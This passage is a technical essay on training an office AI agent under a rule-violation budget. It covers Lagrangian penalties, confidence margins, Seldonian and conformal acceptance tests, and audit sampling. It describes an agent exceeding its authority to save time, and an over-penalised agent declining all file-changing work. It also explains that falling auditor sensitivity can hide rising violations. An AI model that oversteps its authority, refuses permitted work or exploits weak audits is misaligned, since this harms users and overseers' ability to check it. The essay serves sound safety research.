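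Choosing by reward helped in these tasks because a fall subtracted 1,000 points from the reward and ended the episode, so high reward and safe behaviour went together. The two conflict for an office agent that saves time by exceeding its authority.

### The price of each error

The multiplier gives a price for excess caution. Let J* be the best reward available within the budget, and λ* the multiplier at which the agent just meets it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes that the penalised problem at the right multiplier has the same best value as the original constrained problem. No policy can therefore make J(π) − λ*(p − d) larger than J*. If a policy leaves u = d − p of its budget unused, then

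J(π) ≤ J* − λ*u.

The lost reward is at least λ* times the unused budget u, and close to that amount when u is small and the policy is otherwise well trained. With a neural network of limited size, the relation is only approximate.

For an office agent that uses half its budget, the loss is at least 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 points per episode, or 250 points per batch. In the straight-line model, the loss is about 310 points per batch, because avoiding each further violation loses more points than avoiding the one before.

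The expected number of extra violating episodes is the amount by which the violation rate exceeds the budget, times the number of episodes run. At 1.5 times the budget, the office agent produces 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 extra violating episodes per batch. If nobody notices for 20 updates, the total reaches 100. The company gains some reward from each of these episodes, but at most 50 points.

Swings in the violation rate around the budget also reduce reward, even if the average rate equals the budget, because the agent loses more when the rate is below the budget than it gains when the rate is the same distance above. In the straight-line model, the average loss per episode is v/(2a), where v is the variance of the violation rate and a is the amount by which one point of λ lowers that rate. If the standard deviation is half the budget, the loss is about 63 points per batch.

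To compare the two errors, the company has to value the harm from a violation in the same units as reward. If an extra violation does more than 50 points of harm, exceeding the budget is worse than leaving the same amount unused, which is one reason for a safety margin. But if violations within the budget do that much harm too, the budget is too generous.

### Signs in the training logs

The estimated rate is a poor guide to which error is occurring. With the ordinary update, an average close to the budget is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since λ can return to its starting value only if the estimated gaps add up to zero. It is more useful to compare the estimates with what λ has done. The company can compute

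λ_K − λ_0 − η × (sum of all logged gaps p̂ − d).

For an ordinary update that never reaches its floor, this is exactly zero, however noisy the audits are. A positive result means the code has discarded decreases, and a negative result means a cap or decay has removed some of the penalty.

Suppose the auditors find 10 violations in 100 updates, half what the budget allows. The gaps add up to 10/200 − 100 × 0.001 = −0.05, so λ should have fallen by 50 points at η = 1,000. If it has fallen by only 10, something in the code has added 40 points.

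| Sign | Likely error | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays high while the audits find far fewer violations than the budget allows | Caution | A signal that counts only excesses, or a floor on noisy estimates |
| The average working multiplier is higher than the formula gives for the pooled estimate | Caution | The fixed scale ρ and the order of averaging and flooring |
| λ stays at its maximum while violations remain above the budget | Violation | The cap, or a kind of violation that barely responds to the penalty |
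| λ is lower than the logged gaps can explain | Violation | The cap or a decay after clean batches |
| λ ends far below its recent average, after a run of clean audits | Violation by the last policy | The sawtooth, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint |
| λ ends far above its recent average, just after a find | Caution in the last policy | The sawtooth |

The last two signs can also be used to roughly estimate the size of the error. If λ ends 20 points below its average over the last 100 updates, and the agent met its budget at that average, then the final violation rate is about 1.4 times the budget under the straight-line model.

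A fall in the auditors' sensitivity leaves none of these signs. If the auditors go from catching 90 per cent of violations to catching 45 per cent, the loop lowers λ until they find as many as before. The true violation rate doubles, but reward rises and the estimated rate returns to the budget, as they would if the agent had learned to work better within the rules. The two cases can be distinguished only by checking the calibration logs described earlier.

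## Tightening the constraint by a confidence bound

When the audits happen to find too few violations, the multiplier falls and the agent goes over its budget. A company can guard against this by adding a safety margin during training, so that the multiplier responds to a cautious estimate of the violation rate instead of p̂. When violations are rare, the most important choice is the formula for the margin. The formula most common in the theory gives the office agent a margin 87 times its budget.

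### Two ways to write the same margin

Let U be an upper confidence bound on the violation rate p, and let β = U − p̂ be its distance above the raw estimate. The company can put U in place of p̂ in the multiplier update, or keep p̂ and train against the smaller budget d − β, which is constraint tightening. Since U − d = p̂ − (d − β), both give the same update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p̂ + β − d)).

If β is a fixed number, the running sum holds the average estimated rate at d − β, and the estimate is as noisy as before. If the company recomputes β from each set of audits, the noise increases. Under the exact interval described earlier, the first violation found in n audits raises p̂ by 1/n but the 95 per cent upper bound by about 1.75/n. Finding that violation by chance therefore moves λ 75 per cent further than it would with a fixed β, so the step size has to be smaller.

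### Optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs

Much of the theory of safety margins comes from algorithms that learn a model of a small environment. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) assign every action the highest reward and the highest cost that the data still allow, then choose the best policy that meets the constraint under those values. The optimistic reward estimates encourage the agent to try actions it has rarely taken, but the pessimistic cost estimates keep it away from them until there is evidence that they are safe.

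Zheng and Ratliff assumed that the agent already knows where each action leads. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, dropped that assumption. Their algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe, whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit d. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. For every state, action and step of the episode, it counts the earlier visits N, averages the rewards and costs observed there, and estimates which state comes next.
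2. It computes a confidence radius √(Z/N), where Z grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem. It adds a multiple of this radius to the reward and 1 + HS times the radius to the cost, where H is the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. The 1 covers the error in the cost, and HS covers the error in predicting the next state.
3. It computes the safe policy's cost under these pessimistic values. If the result is at least (d + c₀)/2, the agent runs the safe policy for another episode.
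4. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those whose pessimistic cost is at most d.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, every policy the agent runs meets the constraint. The total reward lost relative to the best permitted policy grows as √K over K episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier algorithms for the same setting had a similar reward guarantee, but their total constraint violation could also grow as √K.

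The paper uses "zero constraint violation" to mean that every policy's expected cost is within the limit. Individual episodes can still be violations in the sense used for audits, so an office agent that met this condition could still produce 10 violating episodes in every batch.

With a budget as small as the office agent's, the algorithm would hardly ever leave its safe policy. In a toy problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, a budget of 0.001 and a safe policy that never breaks the rule, the agent would have to run the safe policy for about 200 trillion episodes before step 3 let it try anything else at 95 per cent confidence. The constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would use smaller ones, but no plausible reduction would bring the number of episodes down to what an audit team could check.

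The office agent also does not have a small set of states. In the algorithm, evidence about an action's cost applies to every policy that uses the action. But an audit that records one flag per episode measures only the policy that ran. A company that audits a safe policy for months therefore learns very little about the next one, unless a violation predictor transfers the evidence from step to step, which adds the predictor's own errors.

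### Margins that shrink during training

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also describe an algorithm for designers who know that a policy with cost c₀ exists but not which one it is. This one uses a multiplier and tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks from episode to episode. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) simplifies the approach in an algorithm called Safe PSRL. Before each episode, Safe PSRL randomly draws one plausible model of the environment, weighted by how well it fits the data, and computes the best policy for that model at the current penalty. It then raises λ by the policy's predicted cost plus the margin minus the limit. In episode k, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√k.

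The running-sum argument from the previous section explains why a shrinking margin can be enough. With a margin β_k at update k, the same inequality gives

sum of (p̂_k − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/η − sum of β_k.

While the algorithm is still learning the environment, its errors can add a total violation that grows as √K over K episodes. Margins proportional to 1/√k in episode k have a sum that also grows as √K. If their constant is large enough, the margins eventually cover the errors, and the expected total violation stays below a fixed number however long training lasts. Kalagarla and colleagues prove this for Safe PSRL.

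A small margin of this kind would also help the office agent. As calculated earlier, raising λ from 0 to 50 at a step size of 1,000 produces about 500 violating episodes above the budget. Suppose the company trains with β_k = 0.00125/√k. The margin starts at 1.25 times the budget and falls to an eighth of the budget by update 100 and 6 per cent by update 500. Over 500 updates the margins add up to 0.054, or about 540 violating episodes. In the straight-line model, λ ends near 53 instead of 50, which corresponds to 530 excess violating episodes. This is less than the 540 from the margins, so the expected total over the whole of training is within the budget.

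The early policies still violate the rule at up to twice the budget, and the later ones offset the excess. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) consider such cancellation unsuitable where a single breach can do serious harm. They count only the excesses over the budget and require their total to be zero, so every policy must stay within the budget. Like the first algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, their method needs a safe policy with a known cost.

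Yu and colleagues use a smaller margin for errors in predicting the next state. An earlier method assumed that such an error could affect the full range of possible future cost at every step. They instead use the fact that the variances of these future costs cannot all be large at once. For an episode of H steps, this lowers the main coefficient in the margin from 2H to 8√H, or from 200 to 80 when H is 100. However, the new formula has further terms, and its main coefficient is no smaller in episodes of 16 steps or fewer. Their reward guarantee comes close to the best possible only when the safe policy's cost is below the limit by an amount proportional to H. With a budget of 0.001 per episode, that cost can be at most 0.001 below the limit.

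In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025), the agent does not know the limit and estimates it from noisy observations. The algorithm can use either a pessimistic limit, tightened by a confidence radius, or an optimistic one that leaves more room to explore. Lost reward and total violation both grow as √T over T episodes, so even the pessimistic limit does not keep every policy within the true limit.

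A company needs this extension if it derives its budget from data, for instance by requiring that the agent commit violations no more often than its employees do. Suppose auditors find 10 violations in 10,000 employee logs. The estimated budget is 0.001, but the exact one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound is 0.00054. Using the lower bound reduces the budget to just over half the estimate, before the company adds any margin for errors in auditing the agent.

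### Bounds for rare violations

The cost estimates in these algorithms use confidence radii of the type given by Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. If the company accepts a chance δ that the bound is too low, the margin for n independent audits is

β = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Yu and colleagues use a sharper inequality for the next-state probabilities but still use a Hoeffding radius for the costs. That radius must hold for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 and occurs when a flag equals 1 half the time. A flag with a rate of 0.001 has a variance about 250 times smaller, but Hoeffding's inequality does not take this into account.

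An empirical Bernstein bound, the type that Yu and colleagues use for next states, uses the observed variance instead of the worst-case variance. The table compares both bounds with the exact bound at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, with no violations in the audits. Margins are in multiples of the budget d = 0.001.

| Bound | Margin, 200 audits | Margin, 10,000 audits | Audits for a margin equal to d |
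|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 87 | 12 | 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 43 | 0.86 | 8,600 |
| Exact | 15 | 0.30 | 3,000 |

Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n, while the other two shrink as 1/n as long as the auditors find no violations. With a budget d of 1 in 10,000, bringing the margin down to d would take 150 million audits with the Hoeffding bound and 30,000 with the exact bound. An algorithm that seems impractical for rare violations may only need a tighter bound, and changing the bound takes one line of code when each label is a single flag for a whole episode.

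These figures apply to one policy at one moment. To be 95 per cent sure that the bound holds at all of 500 updates, the company can divide the permitted error equally among them, using δ = 0.0001 for each. The exact margin for 200 clean audits then rises from 15 to 45 times the budget d, and reducing it to d takes about 9,200 clean audits. The algorithms with guarantees for every episode make the same correction, which is one reason Z contains the logarithm of the number of episodes.

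### When the margin exceeds the budget

With 200 audits per update, every bound in the table exceeds the budget even when the auditors find no violations. The tightened budget d − β is then negative, so no policy can meet it.

The multiplier λ therefore keeps rising. At η = 1,000, the exact bound adds 13.9 points to λ after every clean update and more when an audit finds a violation. Starting from 50, λ reaches about 1,440 after 100 clean updates. In the version of the objective that divides by 1 + λ, reward then has a weight of 0.07 per cent. The agent learns to avoid anything that resembles a violation, perhaps by declining every task that involves changing a file, and no audit result can bring λ down. If the code caps the multiplier, λ stays at the cap, and the company could wrongly conclude that the penalty is still too weak.

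Safe PSRL would have the same difficulty in the toy problem above, where its margin exceeds a budget of 0.001 for at least the first 12 trillion episodes. The algorithm divides λ by a number that grows as √k, so the penalty levels off, but only at roughly 700,000 points per violation, when an episode can earn at most 10.

In the theoretical papers, the agent avoids this by falling back on a safe policy. Zheng and Ratliff note that the pessimistic problem may have no solution in the first episode, so in practice they run the baseline policy until the problem has one. Suppose the office agent has a safe policy that asks the user to confirm every change and never breaks the rule. If we applied step 3 of Liu, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm to whole-episode audits, the agent could leave this policy once the upper bound on its violation rate fell below d/2. That takes about 6,000 clean audits (30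 batches) with the exact bound and 6 million with Hoeffding's. But those audits would show only that asking for confirmation is safe, which the company already knew.

A more practical choice is to cap β at a share of the budget, such as half. The target then stays positive, and λ can fall when the estimated violation rate is below it. The margin no longer has a stated confidence level, so the company should treat it as an allowance for error and not report d − β plus the margin as a proven upper bound.

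### What the margin costs in reward

A simple mixing argument limits how much reward a margin can cost. Let J_s be the reward of the safest policy, whose violation rate is d − ζ, and J* again the best reward within the budget. The margin β must be no larger than the Slater gap ζ. Before each episode, let the agent run the safest policy with probability β/ζ and the best permitted policy otherwise. The violation rate of this mixture is at most

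(1 − β/ζ)d + (β/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − β,

so the mixture meets the tightened budget. Its reward is

J* − (β/ζ)(J* − J_s).

The best policy for the tightened budget earns at least as much as this mixture. Tightening by β therefore reduces the reward by at most a fraction β/ζ of what the agent gains over the safest policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses this argument to limit the reward lost to its own margin. The argument works because the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. A mixture of two policies earns a reward on the straight line between theirs, and the best policy with the same budget earns at least as much.

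Leaving β of the budget unused reduces reward by at least λ*β, where λ* is the value from the previous section. For the office agent in the straight-line model, λ* is 50, ζ equals d, and the best permitted policy earns 0.075 points per episode more than the safest one, or 750 points per batch. A margin of half the budget therefore reduces reward by between 250 and 375 points per batch, which agrees with the 310 calculated earlier.

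The same model applies when the constraint uses an exact upper bound U instead of a fixed margin. The running sum then keeps the average of U at the budget d, so the true rate settles below d, at the value where U averages d. The table assumes that each bound uses n audits of an unchanged policy.

| Audits behind each bound | Violation rate, as share of budget | Reward lost per batch, out of 750 |
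|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | almost 0 | about 750 |
| 4,000 | 15% | 610 |
| 10,000 | 47% | 340 |
| 20,000 | 62% | 220 |
| 100,000 | 83% | 90 |

With 4,000 audits, which was enough to keep an ordinary loop fairly steady, a 95 per cent bound makes the agent give up four-fifths of its gain over the safest policy. With Hoeffding's bound, the agent could not improve on the safest policy at any of these sample sizes.

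### Relaxed and strict guarantees

The Slater gap also affects how many episodes an algorithm needs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the limit by ε and earn ε less than the best permitted policy. Under strict feasibility, it may still earn ε less but must meet the limit exactly. They assume a simulator that can be queried from any state and action. Liu, Li and Yang extend the results to an agent that learns only from episodes it has run. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with A for the number of actions, the number of episodes is

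relaxed: SAH³/ε² and strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

The relaxed figure matches the best possible for learning with no constraint. The strict figure has an additional factor because the margin reduces the reward. Rewards lie between 0 and H, so a margin β reduces the reward by at most (β/ζ)H. To keep this loss below ε/2, the margin can be at most εζ/(2H). The cost estimates then have to be accurate to within the margin instead of within ε. Replacing ε with εζ/(2H) in the relaxed formula gives the strict one, up to a factor of four.

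Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between two options, restated here in terms of violation rates. Suppose a fast way of working earns 10 points and breaks the rule in 0.2 per cent of episodes, while a slow way earns nothing and never breaks it. With a budget of 0.1 per cent, the best policy uses each half the time and earns 5 points. If the agent overestimates the slow way's violation rate by 0.02 percentage points, it has to use the slow way 55.6 per cent of the time and earns 4.4 points, a loss of 11 per cent.

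The Slater gap ζ is at most the budget d, so the strict formula becomes very large when the budget is small. For the office agent, 1/ζ² is at least a million. Relaxed feasibility does not avoid the problem. The table applies both formulas to the toy problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, again without constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Reward within | Violation rate allowed | Episodes |
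|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, ε = 1 | 1 point | any | 50,000 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 points | 0.002 | 50 billion |
| Strict, ε = 1, ζ = 0.001 | 1 point | 0.001 | 5 trillion |

With ε = 1, the relaxed guarantee allows a violation rate of up to 1.001, which is no limit. The guarantee is meaningful only if ε is about as small as the budget d, and the number of episodes required then also grows as 1/d². A designer can set separate tolerances for reward and violations, as Vaswani and colleagues note, but the tolerance for violations still has to be small.

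Anyone who uses these formulas has to check the scale of ζ. Vaswani and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one that seemed to need fewer samples. The earlier paper had divided all rewards and costs by their maximum total, which also shrinks ε and ζ. On a common scale, the earlier result needed more samples. For the office agent, a flag per episode gives ζ ≤ 0.001. If the company instead averaged the flag over 100 steps, the budget and the gap would both be 0.00001, with no change in the agent. Multiplying the cost by 1,000 to make ζ = 1 does not help, because the cost then ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the formulas assume costs between 0 and 1.

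The factor 1/ζ² may also be too pessimistic for rare violations. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, but in the examples they construct for the proof, the constrained quantity is a sizeable share of its maximum. A rare flag has a much smaller variance. Estimating a rate of 0.001 with a one-sided margin of a tenth of the budget takes about 270,000 audits by the normal approximation, compared with 150 million by Hoeffding's inequality. If the budget were ten times smaller, the first number would grow tenfold and the second a hundredfold. This suggests that the number of samples needed for rare violations grows more like 1/d than 1/d², though the arithmetic covers only measuring one policy, not searching for a good one.

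The word "strict" applies only to the policy that Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns. That policy is a mixture of the kind described in the previous section, so the individual policies in it may still exceed the limit.

### Caution during training or a test afterwards

Keeping a margin throughout training makes sense when training itself can do harm. If the office agent learns on the company's real computers, it could delete records during training, and testing the final policy would come too late to prevent that. The company may also have to stop training early and use whatever policy it has, and a margin makes that policy less likely to be over budget.

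With 200 audits per update, the company cannot set a margin that carries a real guarantee. It would have to choose between a fixed allowance, which is safer than a plain estimate but gives no guarantee, and a confidence bound that stops the agent from doing useful work. An over-penalised agent also stops producing the episodes that would show which of its cautious habits are unnecessary. A plain estimate keeps the average violation rate near the budget without giving up reward, and the company can save its audits for testing the final policy on fresh episodes. This plan is better if the agent trains in a sandbox, where any record it deletes is only a copy.

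Even then, some margin is useful towards the end of training, because a policy exactly at its budget will usually fail a test meant to show that it is within budget. In the straight-line model, aiming for three-quarters of the budget loses about 140 points per batch. Using the margin only in the last part of training loses fewer points overall than using it throughout, provided that λ has enough updates left to settle at its new level.

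On real computers, the margin should start large and shrink as evidence accumulates. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm does this by changing how much time it gives a baseline policy, instead of using a penalty. In round k, it runs the baseline policy for one block of steps and the new policy for k − 1 blocks, so the baseline's share is 1/k. If the office agent asked for confirmation in 1/k of its episodes and never broke the rule in them, its overall violation rate would fall by a fraction 1/k. If the agent would otherwise be at its budget d, this gives a margin of d/k immediately, without waiting for the multiplier to adjust.

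The company can also tie the margin to the number of relevant audits. Zuo and He estimate their unknown limit from a window that lengthens with training, for example the most recent half of all episodes, so that old data drop out while the sample grows. For the office agent, this window holds 100 audits for every update so far. The table compares two margins as shares of the budget. One is the 0.00125/√k schedule, which offsets the excess from the start of training. The other uses the normal approximation to cover the sampling error of an agent at its budget with 95 per cent confidence, and is capped at half the budget.

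| Update | Audits in window | Margin to offset the early excess | Margin to cover sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 28% | 50% (limited from 116%) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 13% | 50% (limited from 52%) |
| 500 | 50,000 | 6% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 3% | 12% |

The smaller margin keeps total violations within the budget over the first 500 updates, but it is too small to protect against a bad estimate for the current policy. The larger margin protects against this only if the audits in the window still reflect the current policy. With policy updates as large as those in the earlier reweighting example, even an unlimited window gives only as much information as 8.5 fresh batches, or about 1,700 audits, and the larger margin would stay at its limit of half the budget. The company can therefore lower this margin only after the policy has nearly stopped changing, and should raise it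 again whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new kind of task.

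## Accepting or rejecting a trained policy on fresh audits

A safety margin makes it more likely that the final policy is within its budget, but the company still needs evidence that it is. The training audits cannot supply this evidence, because the policy was adjusted in response to them.

Suppose the office agent's auditors find no violations in 15 updates in a row. Those 3,000 clean audits would be just enough to show at 95 per cent confidence that a fixed policy meets a budget of 1 in 1,000, but this policy kept changing during the run. With a step size of 1,000, the 15 clean updates lowered λ from 50 to 35, so under the straight-line response the agent's violation rate is now 1.3 times its budget. With the larger step size of 4,750, λ has reached zero and the rate is twice the budget. Clean runs this long are also common, since an agent that stays exactly at its budget has about a 99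 per cent chance of producing at least one over 500 updates.

Picking the best-looking of several policies adds the selection bias described earlier, as *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also points out. The company should therefore freeze one policy, run it on new tasks and audit a random sample of the resulting episodes.

### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built a general framework around this idea and named it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

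Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. For an audited agent, g is the violation rate minus the budget, p − d. The probability covers the whole process of data collection, training and testing. If the company repeated that process many times, at most a share δ of the repetitions would return a policy over its budget.

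A common version of the procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into a candidate set and a safety set.
2. Use the candidate set to train and choose one policy.
3. Use the safety set to compute an upper confidence bound on that policy's g.
4. Return the policy if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The last answer counts as safe because the company then keeps whatever it was using before. That answer does not mean the candidate broke its budget, since the safety set may have been too small to tell.

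For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues compare the new policy with the one already in use. With a 0/1 flag for undesirable behaviour, g is the new violation rate minus the old one, so the guarantee is that the rate does not rise. They tested this on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes, using a measure of dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of simulated data. Low blood sugar is much more common than the office agent's violations, so these results are little guide to how much data is needed when violations are rare.

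### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the procedure to language models. They used human comparisons of answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Candidate training then maximises reward while keeping

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

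where τ is the allowed average cost. The factor K combines the sampling error of a training batch, multiplied by four, with that of the safety set, multiplied by two. This pessimism is there to help the candidate pass the later test, which applies Student's t-test to the costs of answers to unused prompts.

The main check of the guarantee used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, δ = 0.1 and 30 training runs on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts. Every candidate passed the safety test, so "No Solution Found" never occurred, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, barely under the promised 10 per cent. The experiment also gives little evidence that the test can reject unsafe candidates, because there were none to reject.

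In a second experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 72,000 prompts and reserved 4,000 for the safety test. They ran the new method once at each of five limits. Its policies met all five, while policies from Safe RLHF, an ordinary Lagrangian method, failed the two strictest. The new method's pessimism did not obviously reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, an AI judge found its answers more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times.

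The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, so its usefulness depends on how accurate that model is. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes the prompts seen in use come from the same distribution as those used in testing.

The t-test is unsuitable for rare violations. Like the normal interval, it gives an upper bound of zero when the audits find no violations, so the policy passes whatever its true violation rate. Even with 4,000 audits and δ = 0.1, the t-test would accept up to two violations, and a policy whose true violation rate equals the budget of 0.001 would pass 24 per cent of the time instead of at most 10 per cent. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid but far too loose for this budget, as the previous section showed. The exact binomial bound avoids both problems.

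### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues do not accept or reject the new policy as a whole. They start from a policy π₀ that the user already trusts and limit how far the new policy π may move from it:

π_β(action) ∝ min(π(action), β × π₀(action)).

As β increases, the combined policy moves from nearly the trusted policy to nearly the new one. The method estimates the risk at each β by reweighting labelled data from the trusted policy and adding one imaginary test case with the worst possible loss. It starts at the safest β and raises it, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the user's limit. The agent can then sample from the combined policy by rejecting some proposed actions, without further training.

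The resulting guarantee is weaker than the Seldonian one because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose a procedure returns a policy that breaks the rule at ten times the budgeted rate one time in ten, and a policy that never breaks it otherwise. Its average violation rate equals the budget, so it satisfies an average guarantee, but it fails a 95 per cent guarantee because it returns a policy that exceeds the budget 10 per cent of the time.

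An average guarantee also requires fewer audits. With equal weights, the condition for a 0/1 flag is (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ d, which 999 clean audits satisfy at d = 0.001. The high-confidence test below needs 2,995 clean audits for the same d. In a test on medical answers, Prinster and colleagues' related method for filtering out false claims kept at least as many true claims as a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

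For budgets this small, however, the guarantee can be too loose. The proven limit is the user's limit plus almost ε, where ε measures the relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. If that change averages 1 per cent, the proven limit for the office agent is 0.011, or 11 times its budget. The experiments used much higher limits. One allowed a violation rate of 20 per cent. In a sequence-design task, performance improved only at limits above 60 per cent, and the uncontrolled policy's violation rate was over 80 per cent.

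The trusted policy also has to take risky actions sometimes. If the office agent's trusted policy always asks for confirmation, π₀ gives zero probability to changing a file without asking, and no value of β allows that action. Prinster and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and suggest mixing the policies slightly so that the assumption holds.

### The test for a budget of 1 in 1,000

The simplest acceptance test for the office agent allows no violations. An agent exactly at its budget produces n clean audits with probability 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. With that many audits, an agent at three times the budget has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

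Good policies usually fail the test too. An agent whose true violation rate is half the allowed rate passes only 22 per cent of the time. Allowing a few violations lets more good policies pass, but the test then needs more audits to keep the same 95 per cent confidence.

| Violations allowed | Audits | Pass rate at three-quarters of budget | At half of budget | At a tenth of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
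| 0 | 2,995 | 11% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 13% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 17% | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 30% | 82% | almost 100% |

A policy at three-quarters of the budget, the target the previous section suggested for late in training, would pass each of these tests less than a third of the time. By the normal approximation, it would need about 90,000 audits to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. A company that can run only a few thousand audits has to aim for about a tenth of the budget instead and give up more reward.

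Before it reads the first log, the company must set the number of audits and the number of violations allowed. If it plans for zero violations, finds one and then switches to the second row of the table, the test no longer has 95 per cent confidence. It can stop and reject the policy as soon as the violations exceed the number allowed, because further audits could not change the result. If the policy's true violation rate is ten times the budget, the test that allows three violations ends after about 400 audits on average.

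A policy that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can have a less than 95 per cent chance of being within budget. Suppose half of the policies tested have violation rates just over the budget and the other half have rates at half the budget. The zero-violation test passes 5 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second, so 18 per cent of the policies that pass are over budget. With the three-violation test, the share is 10 per cent. Passing the larger test is stronger evidence that a policy is within budget, even though both tests have the same stated confidence.

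With the error rates used earlier, a single auditor would raise about 15 false alarms in 2,995 clean logs, so almost no policy could pass the zero-violation test. If a second auditor checks every flag, the test needs about 3,700 audits to make up for the violations the pair misses. The company also has to count episodes that share a task as fewer independent audits.

### Several candidates and repeated attempts

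Each test of a policy just over its budget has nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing it. If a company tests 20 such policies separately, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

Dividing the permitted error by 20 restores the guarantee. Each policy then needs about 6,000 clean audits instead of 2,995, or about 120,000 for all 20 policies. Choosing one candidate using the training data and running fresh audits only on that one requires far fewer audits.

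Another option is to test the policies in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the most ambitious, and stop at the first failure. The company then deploys the last policy that passed. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a mistake can happen only if the first over-budget policy in the order passes, which has at most a 5 per cent chance. But the order has to be chosen before testing, and a safe policy near the start may fail by chance and end the search.

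A company whose candidate fails will usually retrain and test again. It can plan for this by allowing an error of 2.5 per cent on the first attempt, 1.25 per cent on the second, and half as much on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. With no violations allowed, the first attempt takes 3,688 audits and each later one takes about 693 more than the one before. Every attempt needs new audits. Logs from a failed test are valuable training examples, but they cannot be used to certify a policy that was trained on them.

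### Checking the result after every audit

With a fixed test, the company may have to reject a good policy because the audit happened to find one violation. The exact bound from a fixed sample is valid for only one look, so the company shouldn't recompute it after every log and stop auditing once it falls below the budget. If the company accepted the policy the first time it passed the zero-, one-, two- or three-violation test, an agent whose true violation rate equals the budget would pass about 11 per cent of the time. With unlimited looks, it would eventually pass almost surely.

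A confidence sequence gives an interval [L_n, U_n] after every audit n such that

Pr(p lies in [L_n, U_n] for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

The company can then stop auditing at any time. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such intervals for certifying datasets of computer code. Its rule classifies a dataset as clean once U_n is at or below the tolerance and as dirty once L_n is at or above it. Until then, the decision is pending.

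One valid sequence for a binary rate comes from a betting argument. Someone who doubts that the rate is p starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each audit at odds that would be fair if the rate were p. By a result called Ville's inequality, if p is the true rate, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Spreading the bets evenly over all possible rates turns k violations in n audits into

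1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

units, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The interval keeps every p for which this amount is still below 1/δ. With no violations, it excludes a rate of 0.001 after about 12,400 audits at 95 per cent confidence.

Most of those extra audits come from bets on rates such as 20 or 50 per cent, which nobody expects. Spreading the bets according to the Beta(1, 999) prior from the section on random audits reduces the number of audits to about 4,740. If the prior is wrong, the test here takes longer, but the error guarantee still holds, provided that the company chose the prior in advance.

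Audits needed to certify a rate below 0.001:

| Violations found | Fixed test | Any stopping time, even bets | Any stopping time, Beta(1, 999) bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 12,400 | 4,740 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 15,400 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 20,100 | 11,200 |

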